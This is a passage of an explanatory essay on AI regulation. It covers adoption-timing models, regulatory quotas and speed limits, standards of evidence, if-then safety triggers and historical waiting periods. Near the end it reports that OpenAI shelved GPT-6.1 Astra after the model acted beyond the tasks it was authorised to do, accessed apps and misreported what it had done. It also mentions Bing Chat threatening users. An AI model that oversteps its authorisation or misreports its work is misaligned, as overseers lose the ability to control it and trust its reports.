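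The assumption that learning doesn't depend on use is harder to accept. In the first column of adoption figures, nobody uses the technology for about 18 years, yet the estimated probability of disaster falls from 20 to 9 percent because no disaster has happened. The assumption might be reasonable for a danger that researchers can find in a laboratory. It makes little sense for the harm an AI tutor does to pupils, since that harm can't appear in schools that don't have one. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made this assumption for simplicity, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors next.

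A second finding, which depends less on the exact numbers, is that companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt too early. In one of the paper's examples, a company bears the square root of the damage multiple, so it counts damage of 4 as only 2. Full adoption of the slower-growing technology then comes after about 31 years, although the best time is after about 43.

Companies may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A single tax on all AI use would delay adoption everywhere, but platforms would still be among the first to adopt. A separate tax for each sector could correct the order, but officials would need to know how much damage AI would do in each one. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a cruder rule that lets low-damage sectors adopt when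 they choose and bars the others until a set date. They prove that some version of this rule is better than no regulation, though officials would still have to pick the right sectors and date.

### A quota for developers who know more than the regulator

The discussion so far has assumed that officials know as much as companies. A developer usually knows more about its own technology, and it may have good reasons to withhold what it knows. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, examines what a regulator should do when it can't tell what a developer will learn, or how quickly. In their model, the developer raises the "level" of a technology step by step and can't lower it again. The developer also wants a higher level than society does, for instance because other people suffer much of the harm.

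They judge each policy by its worst-case guarantee, which is the result society gets if the developer happens to learn in whatever way makes that policy perform worst. Their first theorem is that a fixed fee combined with a hard quota gives the best possible guarantee. The developer pays once to take part, pays nothing for each further step, and must stop at the quota.

If a quota carries no charge per step, a developer that stops before reaching it does so because it has become worried. Society has more to lose, so it would want the developer to stop too. A tax on each step could instead make a developer abandon a technology that it had good reason to think was safe.

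The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where a developer is confident enough to continue but society, knowing the same facts, would stop. Suppose each step brings a gain of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 1 if it is harmful. If it is harmful, society also loses a tenth of the square of the level. A developer that is 51 percent sure the technology is safe will keep going. At level 100, the developer expects to gain 2, while society expects to lose 488. A quota at level 10 would limit society's expected loss to 4.7.

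Their second theorem describes the learning process under which a policy without a suitable quota does worst. The developer either receives conclusive bad news or becomes slightly more confident because none has arrived, and until bad news arrives, the developer is always just confident enough to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic or a financial crash. A long period without a disaster reassures the developer, though it may show only that the disaster is rare.

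A quota that never moved would eventually hold back safe technologies. The paper's third theorem is that a regulator that is learning should raise or lower the quota as its own beliefs change. A developer's private confidence isn't a reason to raise the quota, but if the developer shares evidence that the regulator can check, the regulator's beliefs may change. Developers therefore have some reason to share good news.

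### A speed limit that a regulator would keep

The 2024 quota limits how far a technology can spread. Koh and Sanguanmoo's later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), adds a limit on how soon it can spread that far. The paper accounts for learning both by using the technology and by waiting, including learning about side effects that appear only after enough time has passed.

An adaptive speed limit caps adoption at each date at the highest level the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows. The developer may choose any level up to the cap without paying anything. The regulator adjusts later caps as it learns, but never sets one below the level it has already allowed, because the model assumes that nobody can undo adoption.

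The AI tutor example roughly illustrates the result. If officials can learn both ways and schools can't go back, the first cap is a little over a third of schools. In the second period, the cap rises to all schools if no evidence of harm has appeared, and otherwise stays the same.

Their first theorem says that no policy has a better worst-case guarantee than the cap, whatever the developer learns and however much it favours going faster than society would like. The proof starts with a developer that knows no more than the regulator. With such a developer, the regulator can do no better than choose the level itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The harder part is showing that a better-informed developer never makes society worse off under the cap. If such a developer goes more slowly than the cap allows, it is because it values the chance to stop if bad news arrives. Society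 has more to lose from the bad outcome, so it values that chance at least as much.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator would keep to the policy. Some policies look good in advance but give the regulator a reason to change them later. For example, a developer might deliberately slow down to obtain softer terms, or a regulator might threaten a penalty that it no longer wants to impose once the technology has advanced. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both gives the best guarantee and never leaves the regulator with a clearly better replacement. A replacement is clearly better if it does at least as well in every case the regulator still considers possible, and better in some.

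This guarantee assumes that the regulator keeps the same aims, so a new government or a successful lobbying campaign could still end the limit. The policy with the best worst-case guarantee also doesn't necessarily give the best average result, and a regulator with good information about how a developer learns might do better with a different one. The theorems are most useful to a regulator that has little idea what companies know, as is the case for most governments dealing with AI.

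Slowing down can also give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo report that their results still hold if a harmful technology may become safe over time, for example because researchers develop a vaccine or better safeguards. A year's delay may be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything new about the danger, provided somebody uses the year to reduce it.

### Rivals and other regulators

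All of these models have a single authority that can enforce its decision. If two governments set different caps on software that crosses borders, users can often get it from the country with the looser cap. A national cap can still protect schools or hospitals, which buy through official channels, but it is much less effective for a model that anyone can download.

Foreign rivals also reduce the value of waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* accounts for this by subtracting the loss from entering a market late. In the tutor example with the laboratory study, waiting is worth 0.45 and full adoption 0.38. That margin is small, and adopting at once would be better if delay lost the country more than 0.07 in business to foreign rivals.

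Companies or countries may agree to go slowly together, but each has a reason to break the agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies this problem for AI companies whose internal systems are ahead of those they have released. A long gap between internal progress and release makes cheating more attractive, because the longer a company can hide an advance, the larger the lead it can build before its rivals respond. Governments that want rivals to keep a common pace therefore have a reason to require companies to disclose internal advances early.

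Rivals can occasionally make waiting more attractive. If a similar country put the tutor in all its schools and honestly reported the results, officials elsewhere would learn whether it was harmful before any of their own schools adopted it. Waiting would then be worth 0.72. Waiting for another country's results helps when the harms stay within that country's schools, but not when the technology can hurt people everywhere.

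### Choosing what to cap

A speed limit needs a number that officials can measure, that rises with the danger and that companies can't easily get around. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that a technology's level might be the number of operations used to train an AI model, the research frontier in biology or the number of customers for a financial product. Their theorems apply to any of these, as long as the level determines the harm and the benefit.

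Training operations no longer fit that description well. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's models showed that a cap on training operations can let very capable systems through. Counting users is more informative about harms from widespread dependence, such as pupils losing the habit of working things out. It is much less informative about dangerous knowledge, because a single user could misuse it, and it misses a company's internal use of a model.

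The number of users can also jump. A company that runs a model on its own computers can let in a tenth of its customers at a time. It can't do that once it publishes the weights, so a speed limit for open-weight models has to apply to the decision to publish.

### Harms that stay hidden

In the models of Gans and of Acemoglu and Lensman, confidence that a technology is safe grows as time passes without observed harm. That is reasonable only if any harm would probably have appeared by then. If any damage from an AI tutor would appear only when pupils start work ten years later, nine years without observed harm should leave officials as worried as they were at the start.

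However, a gradual rollout has little purpose when a harm is too well hidden for people to learn about it in time. Suppose schools can't go back and even full use of the tutor has only a 20 percent chance of revealing harm in time. Under Gans's model, every school should then adopt at once if the prior probability of harm is 0.2, because a slow start would teach officials too little to be worth the lost benefits, but no school should ever adopt if it is 0.3. The decision therefore depends on a prior that nobody can estimate well. Officials in that position would do better to look for an earlier sign of the same harm, such as how pupils perform on a day without the tutor.

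Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The second reason is strong, but the first relies on reasoning that their own theorem about weak optimism gives grounds to distrust. Three years without a catastrophe is weak evidence against a danger that is rare or that only more capable systems would pose.

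### People who can't wait

Acemoglu and Lensman add up output over time, so a benefit that arrives a few years late loses only a little of its value, but a patient who dies during the delay gets no benefit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom focuses on such deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he considers only the interests of people alive now. He compares developing an AI far more capable than humans to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Since everyone alive will otherwise die of something, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

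In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom warns that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out important factors. The largest omission is future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction and gain comparatively little from an earlier start. People who give them much weight will accept far longer delays than he does.

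For ordinary technologies, officials can avoid much of this conflict by setting different speeds for different uses. Adoption starts slowly in Acemoglu and Lensman's calibration partly because they assume the new technology is no better than the old one in the first year. Suppose it is 50 percent better from the start in one sector. With the slower-growing technology and the same fear of disaster, that sector should switch immediately unless the yearly damage could exceed about 2.2 times what the old technology produces. So a hospital might use an AI system for patients with no other treatment while schools wait for more evidence, as long as the hospital's use doesn't make the system harder to withdraw elsewhere.

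## Deciding how much evidence is enough to act

Anyone who limits a technology has to decide what evidence would justify tightening or lifting the limit. This requires setting a standard of proof, which is how probable a harm must be before officials act, and assigning the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

The right standard of evidence depends on how much would be lost through each mistake. In the example of the medical AI system, a needless rule loses 3 in a period, while failing to adopt a needed rule gives up a net gain of 7. For that period, the rule is worthwhile if the probability that the system is harmful is above 3 ÷ (3 + 7), or 30 percent. Now suppose that requiring the company to report injuries would impose a burden of 0.1 and let officials prevent harm worth 5 if the system is harmful. That requirement is worthwhile at any probability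 above 0.1 ÷ 5, or 2 percent. Demanding the same proof for both measures would therefore lead officials to restrict too readily or ask for reports too late.

The burden of proof affects how much evidence anyone produces. Suppose an AI system has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and officials may restrict it only if they show that the chance is at least 30 percent. The company can sell the system as long as nobody learns more, so it has no reason to run a test. If the company instead has to show that the chance is below 15 percent before it can sell, it will want a test. One that catches half of all harmful systems and never raises a false alarm would clear the system nine times in ten, because a pass lowers the chance of harm to 11 percent. But if no such test exists, putting the burden on the company has the same effect as a ban.

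### The case for demanding strong evidence

In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet a "high evidentiary standard". Supporters of that view argue that speculative rules are often wrong, and that they persist, favour established companies and stop useful experiments. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), by a software engineer who writes as prof serious, makes versions of all four arguments.

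Some speculative rules have been mistakes. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But critics of regulation chose this example, so it doesn't show how often such rules fail. The record for AI is mixed. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns, including deception by AI models, had been "only theoretical until this year" and now had some empirical support. But the 10²⁶ threshold missed many capable models. In these cases, people guessed better about the danger than about how to measure it. That is a reason to demand more evidence for a rule's technical details than for its general purpose.

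Whether a bad rule persists depends on how likely it is to be repealed, which is unlikely for ordinary statutes and more likely for executive orders. According to prof serious, engineers may also build a rule's requirements into technical systems, which can then outlast the rule.

The argument that regulation favors established companies rests partly on compliance costs. A cost of $2 million a year is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 20 percent for one with $10 million. Legislators can exempt small companies, as California partly did in SB 53, so this objection is more about how a rule is drafted than about how much evidence supports it. The argument is harder to answer when a rule limits who may build powerful models at all, because the limit itself reduces competition.

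The most serious worry is about experiments, because a ban can stop the learning that would justify lifting it. This is a good argument against banning the AI tutor in every school, but it hardly applies to requiring reports on what happens in schools that use it. Even prof serious calls for an observatory that would receive data and reports of near misses and have a direct route to officials who could quickly restrict a use.

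### The case for acting on weaker evidence

People who favour acting on less evidence argue that evidence lags behind capability, that companies hold most of the evidence, and that some harms can't be repaired.

Slow research does lag behind new models. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial on biological risks, but found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. If a study takes a year and a new model arrives every three months, the results will be about four models old. Old results are more useful for showing danger than safety. If last year's model was dangerous, this year's more capable one probably is too, unless its developer has added safeguards. A finding that last year's model was safe is much weaker evidence about the new one.

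A good record can also mislead people when failures are rare. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Even if one flight in fifty ended in disaster, a shuttle would complete nine flights safely about 83 percent of the time.

Companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private. Casper and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Casper and colleagues also quote legal guidance warning companies that engineers' written concerns may help someone sue them. But AI companies have published some unwelcome results about their own models, and AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* acknowledges that some leading figures in AI draw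 attention to the risks. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to require disclosure, though it is weak evidence that the information a company withholds is alarming.

Waiting for visible harm can also make a problem harder to fix. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a student's program spread to 5 to 10 percent of machines on the internet within a day, but the network's basic design stayed much the same. Still, the risk of permanent harm justifies acting on weaker evidence only if the proposed rule would prevent that harm, and delay can lead to deaths too.

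### What tobacco and fossil fuels show

Casper and colleagues warn that industries have often called for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how tobacco companies responded to evidence that smoking was harmful. By 1954, an American Cancer Society study had found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies paid for public statements that year stressing uncertainty about the harm, although their own research confirmed it. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and cigarette packets carried a mild warning from 1966. The largest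 companies settled with state governments in 1998, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

A report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute in 1968 linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. Exxon's scientists later made forecasts of warming that proved 63 to 83 percent accurate, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. In 1980 the institute published a booklet playing down the risk, six months after an engineer told its own task force that climate change could halt economic growth.

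The evidence against tobacco was already strong in the 1950s and would have met a fairly high standard if neutral judges had seen all of it, so the case mainly shows that it matters who holds the evidence and who judges it. Climate change is a better argument for a lower standard, because acting in 1968 would have meant relying on a forecast of damage that nobody had yet observed. But both examples come from a list of dangers that turned out to be real. A fair test would also count the cases in which an industry asked for more evidence and was right.

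### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring nutrition labels is procedural. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

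They list fifteen goals for such rules. Governments would set up AI institutes and register the most advanced models. Developers would document each model's intended behaviour, internal and independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security, computing use and shutdown procedures. The public would see redacted versions, and courts could compare different developers' documents. The remaining goals are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents.

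Their scores for seven jurisdictions in February 2025 add up as follows:

| Jurisdiction | Goals met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

The scores include proposals that had not become law. These account for all six of Brazil's full or partial marks, both of the American partial marks and one of China's. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents as the list proposes. The scores measure what the rules required, so a government could score well even if nobody read the documents it collected. They are now out of date for the United States, where California has since adopted several of the measures.

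Casper and colleagues call the cost of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible compared with the risks. That is probably true of one form in one year, but it is less certain for fifteen duties that could remain in force for decades and support a profession of auditors. Even if the cost is several times higher than they suppose, justifying reporting duties would still take far less evidence than justifying a ban on selling a model.

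They also criticise *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* because five of its authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The article later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The criticism is fair, but the two sides disagree less than it suggests. The 2024 article applied its high standard of evidence only to highly committal policy. The California report, for which Bommasani was a lead writer, then recommended required disclosure, independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The main disagreement is over substantive rules, for which the evidence may not arrive in time.

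### Policies that help whoever is right

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will escape human control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They also argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In effect, they put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. One could reply that people exposed to a danger they did not choose have a claim to freedom too.

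Narayanan and Kapoor don't think officials should simply wait. They think research could clarify whether AI systems might catastrophically pursue the wrong goals, just as further measurements settled whether an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032, after astronomers put the chance at 2 percent in early 2025. They want governments to fund research on how criminals actually use AI, monitor AI use and failures, and tell researchers which kinds of evidence would be useful. They would also judge every AI policy partly by its effect on evidence. An official could adopt most of this programme along with most of the fifteen goals.

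Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage whatever its source. Laboratories that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and hospitals and power companies can find and repair weaknesses in their software. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. They admit that another part of their programme, encouraging openly published models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

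*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) opposes trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, arguing that such limits gain at most a few months before other developers catch up. Those months could still be valuable if software companies use them to fix the flaws that a new model can exploit, and the paper accepts that testing before release might give defenders useful time. It also concedes that governments have neglected resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. An official who rejects a restriction because resilience would work better still has to make sure that someone funds the resilience work.

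### California's two bills

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. He weakened it in August after industry objections. According to Maria Bustamante, the Assembly then passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored smaller models and covered large ones even when people used them for basic tasks. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science". In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked such a basis and said that companies' voluntary promises were unenforceable.

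Newsom asked three academics to lead an expert report, which appeared in June 2025. In it, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill, but they argued that historical comparisons, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave can count as evidence, as well as observed harm. They wrote that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode.

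They also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. In February 2025 OpenAI rated its model a medium risk for helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In May Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report. A legislative committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and recorded a Senate vote of 37 to 0. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists publishing safety frameworks and reporting serious incidents among the bill's main duties. When Newsom signed it, his office said it built on the experts' recommendations (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

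The second bill imposed lighter duties on companies than the first, even though the evidence of danger had grown. That makes sense if requiring disclosure takes less proof than requiring safeguards, and the year's delay did produce a law that almost nobody in the Senate opposed. But Newsom didn't specify in his veto message what evidence would have been enough for SB 1047, so supporters of safeguards can't tell what to look for, and opponents can always ask for more.

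### Building a trigger

A trigger settles in advance how much evidence is enough to act. It is an observation that obliges someone to take a named action. When a company sets a trigger for itself, people often call it an if-then commitment. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years can agree on a trigger with someone who thinks it will never arrive, because the sceptic believes the action will never be required.

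A trigger for action has to rest on something that people can observe before the harm occurs and measure the same way each time. This is difficult for AI. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. A trigger therefore needs its own standard of proof, because "act if we can show that the model is dangerous" and "act unless we can show that it is safe" would give opposite instructions in this case.

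The margin is the gap between the trigger score and the score at which a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, scores rise by 4 points a month, the developer tests monthly, and safeguards take five months to build. A model could gain 24 points between the last test below the trigger and the day the safeguards are ready. If the test can also be wrong by 6 points, the trigger has to be at 50. If scores rise twice as fast, it has to be at 26. A trigger that low will sometimes go off for models that never become dangerous, so the early action should be cheap, such as starting work on the safeguards. The developer can then use a second, higher trigger to stop the release if the safeguards aren't ready.

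The action should be something a person can check, such as withholding a model from the public until it passes a named test. "Review our approach" is too vague. Whoever judges whether the trigger has been met should lose nothing by saying so, which usually rules out the company.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind handles both the margin and the dangers it can't yet measure. The company sets capability thresholds, links them to test scores and uses forecasts to decide when to prepare safeguards. Its approach covers AI systems up to roughly the level of the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves goal drift (changes in a system's aims over time) and new risks from superintelligence to later research.

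Deferring those risks is reasonable only if a warning will come in time. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities won't jump suddenly when developers add computing power and research effort gradually. But they also think AI might speed up its own development, in which case many gradual steps could happen within a few months. Each deferred risk therefore needs its own trigger, based on how long the postponed research would take.

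### Whether companies keep their triggers

Anthropic published the first major set of if-then commitments in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company committed to adding stricter safeguards if a model reached certain capabilities, and to pausing development if it couldn't add them in time. The commitment worked at least once, in May 2025, when Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to a model even though it wasn't sure the model had crossed the threshold.

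On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. It explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive arguing against unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to report publicly on its models' risks every three to six months. It also set nonbinding public safety goals.

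Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the commitment to pause had always been weaker than many people believed. Since its second version, the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. The prospect of a costly pause also gave the company a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold. They think an honest change was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. But they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting to high risk will alarm people much less than a pause would have. They add that if the problem is that rivals won't stop, Anthropic should push harder for laws that bind everyone.

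Other critics were harsher. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders consider the commitments broken, and that some no longer believe any AI company's safety promises. "Broken" may be too strong, since Anthropic never refused a pause that its policy required. But outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw just before keeping it becomes difficult.

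OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week halt to certain training that summer after an incident involving Hugging Face, and a longer halt for some larger training runs. In August the company said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the company's "critical" level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released the model in September but gave only a small group of trusted testers access to its strongest cyber capabilities.

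Later that month OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026). One tested whether the model stayed within the tasks people had authorised, and the other whether it reported what it had done. By shelving the model, OpenAI gave up what *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes as an expected major improvement in working without human help.

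OpenAI's decision to shelve the model shows that a company will sometimes withhold a finished product, but this was an easier test than the one Anthropic avoided. OpenAI could compare two models on the same evaluations, so the result was fairly clear. It already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and it gave up one release without promising to stop developing better models. A pause by Anthropic might have lasted indefinitely while its rivals continued. The commitments that held in 2025 and 2026 mostly required limited sacrifices, unlike the one that failed. A few decisions by two companies can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to doubt any voluntary trigger that commits a company to an action that would let competitors overtake it.

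Wiener's objection to voluntary promises applies to both companies, because each set its own standard and judged for itself whether it had met that standard. SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but they still write those frameworks themselves. A legislature that wants a trigger to hold despite competition would have to apply it to every competing developer and have someone other than the developers judge whether it has been met.

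## Making a waiting period produce information

A waiting period is a fixed time during which a government suspends either a technology or its regulation so that people can learn more. But a waiting period doesn't ensure that anyone uses the time to learn, just as a trigger is useless unless somebody takes the measurement that would set it off.

In the medical AI example with no locked-in harm, waiting was worth 1.26 because officials were sure to know the truth by the second period. Suppose instead that they have only a chance *q* of detecting a harmful system by then, and never raise a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 1.26 × *q*. If nobody is assigned to look for harm and *q* is 0.1, waiting is worth 0.13. If a research programme raises *q* to 0.6, the same delay is worth 0.76, so officials should be willing to pay up to 0.63 for the programme, about a fifth of what the rule would cost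 in one period.

The United States has tried waiting periods several times, and most of them taught it less than they could have.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s researchers at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in February 1923. In October 1924 five workers died and 35 others fell seriously ill at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey that handled the concentrated additive. As Rosner and Markowitz recount in *A 'Gift of God'?*, New York City and several states banned the fuel. In May 1925 its maker, the Ethyl Corporation, suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General agreed to appoint a committee of scientists to investigate.

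The committee had about seven months. It studied 252 men in Ohio. It compared drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with others who used ordinary petrol, and with men from two factories full of lead dust. The doctors who examined the men did not know which group each man belonged to. Drivers who used leaded petrol excreted no more lead than other drivers. Garage workers who handled it excreted somewhat more, and more of them had the speckled red blood cells that lead can cause, but none had clear symptoms after about two years of exposure. In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that officials regulated its distribution and use.

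That was a reasonable reading of two years of evidence. The committee also warned that longer exposure or wider use might cause chronic disease. It urged Congress to pay for further government studies and wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse".

Sales resumed that June, and the investigation lapsed. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reports that the Public Health Service refused to fund more research and left it to the industry. Most of the work went to Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director. The lead industry paid his salary and funded his laboratory, which he later described as the only source of new information on safe levels of lead. Nriagu estimates that Americans burned more than 6 million tons of lead in petrol between 1926 and 1985.

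The first effective challenge came in 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead. In December 1973, almost 48 years after the committee reported, the Environmental Protection Agency issued the first health-based US limit on lead in petrol. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), two officials who worked on the limit, recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* that nearly all the relevant studies until then had favoured the lead industry. Between the late 1970s and about 2000, the share of young American children with high blood lead fell by 98 percent, though controls on other sources of lead probably helped.

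Further public research might not have found the harm quickly. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) points out that before the 1940s nobody could measure lead in small enough quantities to understand what the fuel was doing. But the committee's own methods had already detected a difference among garage workers, so examining the same men every few years would have been a sensible start. No public body had a duty to look for harm, and some twenty years passed after better instruments became available before an independent scientist used them to challenge the industry's account.

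### The spaceflight learning period

Congress let commercial spaceflight go ahead while postponing most rules to protect the people on board. Since 2004, a "learning period" has barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from proposing those rules. The FAA can still protect people on the ground, and passengers have to confirm in writing that they understand the risks. Congress originally set the period at eight years because it expected flights to begin soon and wanted to see enough of them to know what rules to write, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period*.

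| When Congress acted | New end of the learning period |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 2012 |
| February 2012 | October 2015 |
| September 2015 | April 2016 |
| November 2015 | October 2023 |
| Autumn 2023 to spring 2024, in short steps | May 2024 |
| May 2024 | January 2025 |
| December 2024 | January 2028 |

Congress made several of these changes as part of much larger laws. SpaceRef's *FAA Extends Safety Regulations “Learning Period” for Commercial Human Spaceflight* describes one that was included in a stopgap spending bill.

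Congress had good reason to grant the early extensions. It had set the period in years, but the learning depended on flights, and after a few flights in 2004, companies carried almost nobody to space until 2018. A period that ended after, say, 50 flights or 15 years, whichever came first, would have suited its purpose better.

The flights did eventually come, and the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) counts 51 missions by May 2025, more than half of them since 2021. Of these, 36 were suborbital, including a Virgin Galactic test flight in 2014 that killed one crew member. The other 15 were orbital and had no deaths, but that is too few to show that orbital flight is safe. Even if each orbital flight had a 1 in 20 chance of killing its crew, 15 in a row would go safely 46 percent of the time. NASA asks companies that carry its astronauts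 to design for a risk of no more than 1 in 270. To show statistically that a spacecraft met that standard, a company would need about 800 flights without a death.

So Congress could never have determined when to stop waiting from a safety record alone. Engineers would have learned more from the same flights by studying near misses and component failures, which are much more common than deaths. But in a study ordered by Congress, the RAND Corporation warned that companies might not share such data for fear of helping their competitors. In 2015 Congress required the FAA to report on voluntary standards, measures of the industry's readiness and a plan for moving to regulation. Those reports were useful but could not replace the companies' own records.

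Congress had asked for advice, and in 2023 RAND recommended that the learning period end on schedule. The FAA said it was ready. Major industry groups replied that they first needed more experience and shared safety knowledge. Congress sided with the industry and extended the period. According to SpaceNews, companies had made a similar argument for earlier extensions. The companies' slow progress on standards justified prolonging a wait that benefited them.

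The delay has not clearly caused deaths. Investigators of the 2014 crash did not recommend new regulations, and companies have strong commercial reasons to keep their customers safe. But after twenty years, the FAA still has not written the rules that the flights were meant to inform, and in 2023 it estimated that writing them would take about five years.

### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

In 1998 Congress barred state and local governments from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years and set up a commission to study how to tax electronic commerce. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*, Congress extended the ban in 2001, 2004 and 2007, twice in 2014 and three times in 2015, once by only eleven days, then made it permanent in February 2016. The Tax Adviser reports that the Senate vote was 75 to 20. The dates in the text of the *Internet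 Tax Freedom Act* (1998) show that the ban also lapsed twice, for several weeks in 2001 and for thirteen months from November 2003.

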